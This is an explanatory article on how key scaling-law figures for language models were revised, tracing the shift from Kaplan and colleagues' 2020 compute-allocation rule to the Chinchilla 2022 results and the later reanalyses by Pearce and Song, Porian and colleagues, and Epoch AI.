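# How Foundational Measurements in Machine Learning Were Revised

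## What the figures are and the four ways they change

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and its developers must decide how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, advised them to put most of any increase in computing power into a larger model. Twenty-six months later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reversed that advice. They concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate, and that the big models of the time were far too large for the computing power used to train them.

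Machine learning relies on a fairly small set of measured figures. Some describe how a model's errors fall as it grows. Others give models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), how fast chips and training methods improve, or how much energy a model uses. Companies use these figures to plan expensive training runs, forecasters extend them years ahead, and lawmakers have written a few into law. Many of the figures have since changed, some by a factor of ten.

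### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model's size, N, is the number of adjustable values, called parameters, that it contains. During training, a program feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The amount of data, D, is the number of tokens used in training.

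Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. Researchers usually state it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 2.0 nats means a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token, and 1.9 nats means about 15%. The lowest achievable loss is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

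A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The total for a whole training run is the training compute, C, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four.

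Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their rule, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, an earlier model with the same compute budget, so the estimate for Chinchilla is within about 2% of that figure. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³, about an eighth too low. The formula is approximate and omits a cost that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that the formula may not hold for models that take in 128,000 tokens or more.

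Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. The compute-optimal split between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

### Power laws and extrapolation

Two quantities x and y follow a power law, y = A × x^α, if multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a corresponding fixed factor. The exponent is α. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with model size with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion.

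Taking logarithms of both sides of a power law, y = Ax^α, gives log y = log A + α × log x. A power law is therefore a straight line with slope α on a chart with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a tenfold increase. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Scaling laws are useful because researchers can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to predict the loss of a model they cannot yet afford to train.

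The weak point is the slope. Suppose that experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOPs show the best model for that budget to have 100 million parameters, and a developer wants the best size for 10²⁴ FLOPs, six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) further on. If the best size grows as C^0.50, it rises by 10^3.0 and the answer is 100 billion parameters. If the exponent is 0.55, it rises by 10^3.3 and the answer is 200 billion. Across a single order of magnitude the two exponents differ by only 12% in their predictions, which the noise in a set of small experiments could easily hide. In general, an exponent that is wrong by δ puts the forecast off by a factor of 10^(δk) after k orders of magnitude:

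| Error in the exponent | 1 order of magnitude | 3 orders | 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02× | 1.07× | 1.15× |
| 0.05 | 1.12× | 1.41× | 2.0× |
| 0.10 | 1.26× | 2.0× | 4.0× |

The exponent relating optimal model size to training compute is 0.73 in the 2020 paper and 0.50 in the 2022 paper. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, that difference changes the predicted model size by a factor of 24.

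One bad measurement can produce a wrong slope. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated how a single error affects a straight line fitted by least squares to evenly spaced points. An error at either end of the range tilts the whole line, but one near the middle has little effect. With four measurements, each at ten times the scale of the one before, an error in the logarithm of the loss at the largest scale passes in full into a forecast one step further out. By their formula, it is multiplied by 2.5 at six steps, so a loss measured 2% too high makes that forecast about 5% too high. A 5% error matters because Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent of loss against compute at 0.050, and with so shallow a slope, cutting the loss by 5% takes about 2.8 times the compute.

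The line may also bend. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the law as L = L∞ + A × X^−α, where X is size, data or compute and L∞ is the floor. On logarithmic axes, only the loss above the floor follows a straight line, and only between an early plateau, where the model has learned almost nothing, and the floor itself. Fitting a line to the raw loss without accounting for the floor overestimates future improvement. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) measured this error on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A plain power law fitted to the five smallest models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a third fitted constant, which lets the line curve, cut the average error on the held-out larger models from 22% to 6% on one version of the training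 text and from 22% to 10% on another.

The floor is hard to estimate from small models because their results are far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to independent samples, each of 128 runs at four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely.

Extrapolation can still succeed. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for models of particle collisions on runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then trained five more models at up to 113 times that compute. The worst prediction was off by 0.66%. This result covers two orders of magnitude in one field, with one consistent training recipe. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be extrapolated, and only 13 of the 51 papers in their survey trained any model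 above 2 billion parameters. A close fit within the data does not show how far a law will hold beyond it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models on random walks over graphs and found that, as data grew, power laws fitted the results with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponential curves. The paper still treats accuracy several orders of magnitude beyond the data as a matter for discussion.

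Figures that grow with time, such as the computing power of chips, tend to multiply by a fixed factor in each fixed period, so they form a straight line on a chart where only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the dates are evenly spaced. The usual summary is the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which is fourfold for six months, about 2.5-fold for nine, and 1.4-fold for two years. A yearly growth factor of g gives a doubling time of 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, so tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Small errors in the doubling time compound, so that over five years a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every six months but 380-fold if it doubles every seven.

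### Four causes of revision

Statistical offices have thought about revisions for longer than machine learning researchers have, because they regularly revise figures such as gross domestic product. In *A framework for recording and communicating revisions*, Tebrake (2019), a statistician at the International Monetary Fund, attributes revisions to changed concepts and definitions, fuller source data, mistakes, and new methods. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, announces major revisions in advance and has a separate category for unscheduled ones, which usually follow the discovery of an error. Machine learning has no such schedule or office. Its figures change when somebody happens to check them again, and they change for four reasons.

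One reason a figure changes is that the original estimate was wrong when published, even for the cases it covered, because of a fault in the data or the fitting procedure. For example, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted a partial reconstruction of the 2022 data, without any new training runs, and the exponent for model size moved from 0.46 to 0.51.

Sometimes the estimate was sound but held only within a limited range, and the mistake was extrapolating beyond it. For example, the Pythia line fit models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but failed at 12 billion.

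A figure can also go out of date because the world has changed. The largest dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and 530 billion two years later, and both numbers were right at the time. Tebrake would not count this as a revision, because in national accounts a revision is the difference between two published versions of the same data point. That rule is sensible for an office that dates every number, but people tend to quote machine learning figures without the date, and a forecaster who starts from a stale value goes wrong just as surely as one who starts from a miscalculated one.

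Lastly, a figure can change because the definition of what to count changes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trained five small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Neither count is a mistake, and researchers disagree about how much the choice matters in general, since Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and each gave a reasonable law. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain how parameters or FLOPs were counted, so a reader often cannot tell whether two figures measure the same thing.

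A revision can have two causes. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 exponents to how the 2020 study counted parameters, combined with the small scale of its models.

### Correction lag and persistence

The correction lag is the time from a figure's first publication to the first published correction. For the 2020 advice on model size, it was 26 months. Calculating it takes only two dates, but someone has to judge which publication counts as the correction. The closest benchmark is for retracted papers, where *Self-correction in science* found a mean of 3.9 years from publication to retraction, a median of 2, and a range of 0 to 26. A minority of very slow cases pulls up the mean. Such averages are probably too short, because they leave out wrong figures that nobody has caught yet.

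Persistence is the time an old figure stays in use after its correction has appeared. It is much harder to measure, because people seldom record which number they used and the old figure's use may tail off without ever stopping. Citations are the obvious substitute, but they can mislead whether they are to the original paper or to the correction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. An article that cites a correction may not accept it either. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked at 613 articles connected with three papers that had exposed scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it.

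AI research does not look like an exception. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that 51.1% of retracted AI articles had citation rates above the norm for their field, though this is weaker evidence because the ratio mixes citations from before and after the retraction. A superseded scaling exponent is even harder to track than a retracted paper, because the old article carries no notice and people still cite Kaplan and colleagues for good reasons, such as the 6ND formula.

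### Kinds of evidence

Training experiments can change one thing at a time, so they can distinguish a bad estimate from a narrow range or an odd way of counting. But large runs take so much compute that researchers work with small models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, when data grow in proportion to model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Small models are also sensitive to their training settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one.

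Refitting published data needs no new training runs and can expose a bad fit or an implausibly narrow margin of error. It cannot repair a fault in the original runs, and it depends on what the original researchers released. In Li and colleagues' survey, 19 of the 51 papers came with analysis code and 17 with scores or saved models.

Records of released models show what developers did, which makes them good evidence on persistence and real change, though a developer's choice is not proof that it was the best one. In a benchmark audit, reviewers recheck the questions and answer key. They can find faults in the test or contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Trends fitted to dated measurements can detect real change over time, subject to the problems with slopes described above. A company's disclosure can immediately settle whether an outside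 estimate was right, but only for the models the company chooses to discuss. Studies of citations and news coverage track a figure in print but miss internal documents, such as a firm's or ministry's spreadsheets, that may still use the old number.

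## Training experiments on model size and data

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found that training text should grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues noted this finding, but their own runs at OpenAI, published in January 2020, led them to conclude that model size should grow faster.

### The 2020 runs and their rule

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports experiments on transformers, the standard design for language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, and each step updated the parameters once using a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each of these runs therefore processed 131 billion tokens, more than five times the length of the text collection, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

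Because the loss is recorded throughout training, one long run also gives the loss for every smaller budget. For any budget, the researchers could pick the model with the lowest loss at that point. They then corrected for batch size. Above a "critical" size, a larger batch wastes compute because the extra text barely improves each adjustment, and their fixed batch was above that size wherever the loss was still high. From separate tests, they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches. After this correction, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. The exponents add up to one because compute is proportional to N × D. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

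Their main comparison was with the usual practice of training a model until its loss almost stops falling. They calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped when its loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach, gets to the same loss with 65% less compute. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also gave reasons to doubt its rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The researchers had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) for runs that stopped early, the kind the rule recommended. The rule also contradicted another of their results. Under it, the amount of text grows so slowly that the loss forecast from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss that much text should allow. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days,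 or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, and warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They thought that point was many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, which DeepMind described in a 2021 paper, used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, about two-thirds of the estimate.

### The 2022 runs and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

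They estimated the best split in several ways. One used whole training curves. They trained each model size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and then found the lowest-loss run at each of 1,500 budgets. Model size and data both grew as C^0.50. Another method held the budget fixed. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained models of many sizes and gave each one just enough text to use up the compute. Loss plotted against size then makes a valley, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and got exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data. The same method gave 0.50 for size on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. (A further method, a single formula fitted to every loss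 at once, gave the 0.46 that *Chinchilla Scaling* later corrected.)

The first direct test compared two models, each trained with 10²¹ FLOPs. One had 4.74 billion parameters, the size recommended by the 2020 rule, and the other had 2.80 billion, the size predicted from the new training curves. Their proportions and training settings were alike, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. The second test compared Gopher with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also slightly outperformed a model with 530 billion parameters at predicting the last word of a passage, 77.4% to 76.6%.

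The smaller of the two tests is the cleaner one, because Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size. Chinchilla used a newer version of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model in response to its errors), split text into tokens slightly differently and trained on a somewhat different mix of sources. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the newer optimiser by itself lowered the loss of a small model.

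### The two rules at Chinchilla's budget

The 2020 rule sets the number of parameters at N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, where C is training compute in FLOPs. Chinchilla's compute budget is 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs by the formula 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. For that budget, the rule gives a model of about 800 billion parameters, which could be trained on only 120 billion tokens, or 0.15 per parameter.

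At the 2022 ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute formula becomes C = 120 × N², so N is the square root of C/120, which is 70 billion parameters.

The older figure depends on how compute is counted. The 2020 rule uses corrected compute, the amount a run would need with very small batches, and a run at the critical batch size uses twice as much. On that reading, only half of Chinchilla's budget should go into the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues must have read it this way, because halving the compute reproduces the 4.68 billion parameters they quote for the 2020 rule at 10²¹ FLOPs.

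| Rule, at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, full compute | about 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute halved | about 490 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The gap is therefore sevenfold or twelvefold. At full compute, the two rules agree near 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where both give a model of about 340 million parameters, well inside the 2020 size range. Above that point, the ratio between the two model sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 for each tenfold increase in compute.

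Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that, if the 2022 law is correct, a developer following the 2020 rule at 2023 compute levels would need about 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This penalty is much smaller than the gap in model size because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. At the scale of the 2020 experiments, the penalty almost vanishes. The 3.7 figure applies only to developers who followed the old rule closely, and for many models, outsiders don't know what recipe the developer used.

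### Three explanations for the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate from near zero during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. The 2020 models all had the same schedule, which reached zero only at 131 billion tokens. So a loss measured at 5 billion tokens came from a run whose learning rate was still near its maximum, and a run planned to stop there would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly raises the final loss. They reasoned that this had made short training look worse than it is and had helped to push up the exponent for model size. They also pointed to the small size of the 2020 models, since they saw a slight bend in their own results at larger scales. They never measured how much the schedule changes the exponent.

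Pearce and Song, who blame the uncounted embedding, needed only numbers that the two papers had already published. The 2020 study had left the embedding out of its compute estimates as well as its parameter counts. The embedding has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, so it grows in proportion to the model's width. The rest of the model grows roughly with the cube of the width, because developers make models deeper as they make them wider. The embedding should therefore grow with the cube root of everything else, and the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper fit that pattern closely:

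total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N excludes the embedding parameters. A model with 1 million other parameters has 4.7 million in its embedding, over 80% of the total. The embedding's share falls to 4.5% in a model with 1 billion other parameters and 0.3% in one with 70 billion.

They then put this expression into the loss formula from the 2022 paper, which has a floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the text grows:

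L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

When every parameter is counted, the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.51 with the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*. When the embedding is left out of the count, the relation is no longer a power law. On logarithmic axes, its slope is β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76, for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. In between, the slope briefly rises above 0.76, around the size where the embedding makes up half the model (about 10 million other parameters).

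Finally, they simulated training curves for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, the range of the 2020 study, and fitted a straight line to the best ones. The slope was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones, compared with the published 0.73. Leaving out the embedding and stopping at 1.5 billion parameters could therefore have produced roughly the 2020 exponent, even if the models followed the 2022 law exactly.

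Their small experiment, with exponents of 0.49 and 0.74, checked this calculation. The models had 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, and each trained on 262 or 524 million tokens of book text. By their formula, more than four-fifths of the parameters in such models are in the embedding, so the experiment shows the effect at its strongest.

Pearce and Song applied the same reasoning to the exponent that relates loss to compute. The 2020 paper gives an exponent of 0.057, using a formula with no floor on the loss. The 2022 constants imply 0.155, or 0.178 after correction, for the part of the loss above the floor. Pearce and Song fitted the formula without a floor to the simulated small models, leaving out the embedding's compute, and got 0.066 to 0.069. Near a loss of 2.6 nats, both formulas predict that doubling the compute reduces the loss by almost the same amount, about 4%. At 2.0 nats,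 the formula with a floor predicts a reduction of only about 1%.

In the same month, June 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the expensive route and reran the 2020 experiment. They trained 16 models of 5 to 901 million parameters at budgets that doubled from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, over 900 runs in all. They began by copying the old batch size, schedule and way of counting, and then changed one thing at a time. At each stage they fitted a new power law and extended it to Chinchilla's budget. The results on their larger text collection were:

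| Stage | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's budget | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 3 trillion | 3 to 4 trillion |
| Count the last layer's operations | 0.706 | 787 billion | 630 to 916 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion | 249 to 355 billion |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion | 152 to 240 billion |
| Tune the optimiser, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion | 70 to 86 billion |

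The last layer turns a model's internal state into a score for each of some 50,000 vocabulary entries. Leaving it out of the parameter count reduced the smallest model from 5.2 million parameters to 0.33 million, a factor of almost 16, and the largest by only 8%. Because compute is estimated as 6ND, each model's estimated compute fell by the same factor as its parameter count. On a logarithmic chart of model size against compute, this moves the points for small models down and to the left along a line of slope 1, while the points for large models hardly move. The slope of a line fitted to all the points therefore shifts away from 0.5 and towards 1.

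The old warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only 100 million tokens, so its training should end about 6% of the way through the warm-up. Small models therefore did best with far more text than they would otherwise have needed. Once past the warm-up, the best amount of text hardly rose with compute, so extra compute appeared to be best used almost entirely for larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

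Tuning the batch size mattered because a small model trained with batches of 524,288 tokens gets only a few hundred parameter updates in its whole run. The tuned batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and the learning rate and one other optimiser setting were changed to match.

The changes in the table's last two rows are not cumulative. The final stage drops the decay added in the stage before it and keeps the learning rate constant after the warm-up, as the labels on Porian and colleagues' chart show. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent from 0.602 at the warm-up stage to 0.497 without decay. The last layer accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34, and the warm-up and the tuning for about 0.10 each.

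### Where the explanations conflict

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the way of counting, and Porian and colleagues only about two-fifths, though both studies find it was the largest single cause. They differ partly because they set out to explain different numbers. Porian and colleagues started from the 2020 paper's raw exponent of 0.88, taken from a chart of the results before the batch-size correction, and Pearce and Song from the published 0.73, which came after it. Porian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the published figure, getting 0.717 when they kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the omission of the last layer. This suggests that both errors contributed to the 0.73. Pearce and Song's simulation reaches 0.74 to 0.78 without any warm-up error, which leaves nothing for the warm-up to explain. But the simulation may overstate the effect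 of counting, since it includes models of under a thousand parameters, in which the embedding accounts for nearly all the parameters. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute and varied the warm-up directly, so their breakdown of the causes is better supported.

The two papers also give different reasons for changing the parameter count. Pearce and Song think the embedding belongs in a model's size because it holds learned information about words. Porian and colleagues count the last layer because it takes a great deal of computation, while looking up a token in the embedding takes almost none. The embedding and the last layer have the same dimensions, so the two counts are nearly the same.

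Both sets of experiments contradict Hoffmann and colleagues on learning-rate decay. In Porian and colleagues' runs, matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final stage reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay. Pearce and Song replaced one decayed run per model with six runs of different lengths. By Hoffmann and colleagues' account, this should have lowered the exponent, but it rose from 0.46 to 0.49. A constant learning rate also gave 0.49 when tuned for each model, but 0.58 when all the models shared one rate.

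Hoffmann and colleagues were right that a badly matched decay raises the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that this effect persists at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation would also be stronger if "schedule" included the warm-up, which turned out to matter. Porian and colleagues considered that reading but rejected it because the 2022 experiment offered as evidence varied only the decay. More than two years after both studies had found other causes, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still repeats the older account, attributing the 2020 error to reading results from early, unfinished training.

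### What moves the best ratio

Controlled runs are better for finding errors in an old study than for determining the best size of a large model. In their main experiment, Porian and colleagues used at most about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so their 77 billion figure is an extrapolation, and its interval reflects only the scatter in the small runs. They also tuned the settings for each size at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their results towards that ratio, though their checks suggest that the effect is small. The 2022 team had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and the bend in their results suggested that the best large models might be smaller still.

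Each of these experiments also used a single recipe, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the recipe. Better data may lower it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several ways of selecting training text from two large web collections and found a best ratio of about 10 to 12. This ratio did not change noticeably with compute or selection method, so the best model size and amount of data still grew at equal rates. At a fixed compute budget, model size varies inversely with the square root of the ratio, so a lower ratio changes model size less than proportionally. At Chinchilla's budget, 11 tokens per parameter would mean a model of 94 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

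It is less clear whether cleaner text also changes the exponent. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, an open imitation of the 2020 text collection, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the text more than once, since the collection has only about 30 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding a term for data quality to the 2022 loss formula, on the grounds that a billion good tokens can be worth far more than a billion noisy ones.

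Even the constant ratio of tokens to parameters can fail outside ordinary text. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) trained models on written descriptions of molecules and found that the best number of tokens per parameter fell steadily as compute rose, much as the 2020 rule implied for English. However, its compute budgets ran from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a range in which warm-up and batch size distorted the results for ordinary text.

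In sparse models, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its compute therefore depends on its active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) estimates this compute as six operations per active parameter per token. The same model can have a high ratio by active parameters and a low one by total parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, for a given compute budget, adding experts shifts the best split towards more tokens and fewer active parameters. Applying the figure of 20 to the active parameters of such a model would tend to make the active part too large.

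Experiments can locate the best ratio of training tokens to parameters only if they include runs on both sides of it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applied a test of this kind to 24 published designs, and 13 failed because their runs covered too narrow a range of ratios, in some cases only one. The recommended range from a 2024 scaling law for mixture-of-experts models was 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, although every run behind it had used at least 7.57.

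Optimisers are the least settled case. AdamW has long been the usual choice, but a newer optimiser, Muon, reaches the same loss with less compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, and that the exponent relating loss to compute was almost the same for both. A constant factor like this helps at any amount of compute, but it does not by itself determine how to divide the compute between model size and data, which depends on how quickly the loss falls with each.

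*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted the 2022 loss formula to each optimiser, and the fitted constants imply that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.64 under AdamW and C^0.53 under Muon. If so, switching optimisers would shift the exponent by much of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 values. However, the fits are too imprecise to establish this. They also predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but the predicted gap of 0.002 nats is smaller than the fits' typical error, which is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2025 result at frontier scale in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute.

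## Refitting published data on the Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found the best model size from training curves and from loss valleys, and they also fitted a single formula to all their losses. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found, without any new training runs, that this fit was faulty. Its researchers consider the formula the most useful part of the 2022 paper because it predicts the loss for any model size and any amount of text. The other two methods cover only the best combinations of model size and text, so they don't help a developer who deliberately trains a small model for a long time so that it will be cheap to run.

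### The formula and the best split

The formula is the one that Pearce and Song borrowed for their calculation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the text grow.

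With a fixed budget C, the estimate C = 6ND leaves a developer only one choice, because D must equal C/(6N). Putting that into the formula gives the loss as a function of model size alone:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives the condition

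α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The exponent on compute depends only on α and β. If they are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and the best model size and amount of training text grow at the same rate. If α is larger than β, the amount of text grows faster than the model, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget.

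### Rebuilding the data from a chart

Hoffmann and colleagues had published their losses as coloured dots on a chart, where a dot's horizontal position shows a run's training compute, its height the model's size and its colour the final loss. The chart was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates and colour of every shape, so the values could be recovered. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI extracted them for *Chinchilla Scaling*, published in April 2024. They used the axis labels to convert positions into model sizes and FLOPs, and the colour bar to convert colours into losses. The bar has 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

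"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" recovered data for 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. The main result excludes these five and uses the remaining 240.

The fit followed the 2022 procedure. A search starts from a guess at the five constants and adjusts them step by step until the predictions stop improving. The search can stop at a poor solution, so the procedure repeats it from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. The score for each result is the Huber loss of its prediction errors, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a larger one. This limits the influence of a few odd runs.

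The refitted constants gave different answers from the 2022 constants, as the table shows. The last three rows apply the formula for N to Chinchilla's budget.

| | Printed in 2022 | 2022, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
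| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best size at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

Only E and β differ significantly between the two fits. The refit agrees with the other two methods from 2022 and with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used.

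### Rounding and an early stop

Rounding accounts for about seven-eighths of the gap in fit (measured by log likelihood) between the printed constants and the new ones. The printed paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its typesetting source, which anyone can download, give 0.2849. Because β is the exponent of D, the rounding makes the third term 13% too large for a typical run of 10¹¹ tokens, since (10¹¹)^0.0049 is 1.13. That adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, four times the error in reading a loss off the colour bar.

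The remaining gap arose because the search program stopped too early. The program halts when its progress falls below a preset threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over their runs instead of summing them, which made the score, and therefore each improvement in it, hundreds of times smaller. The program stopped while the constants were still some way from their best values. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the 2022 paper, confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

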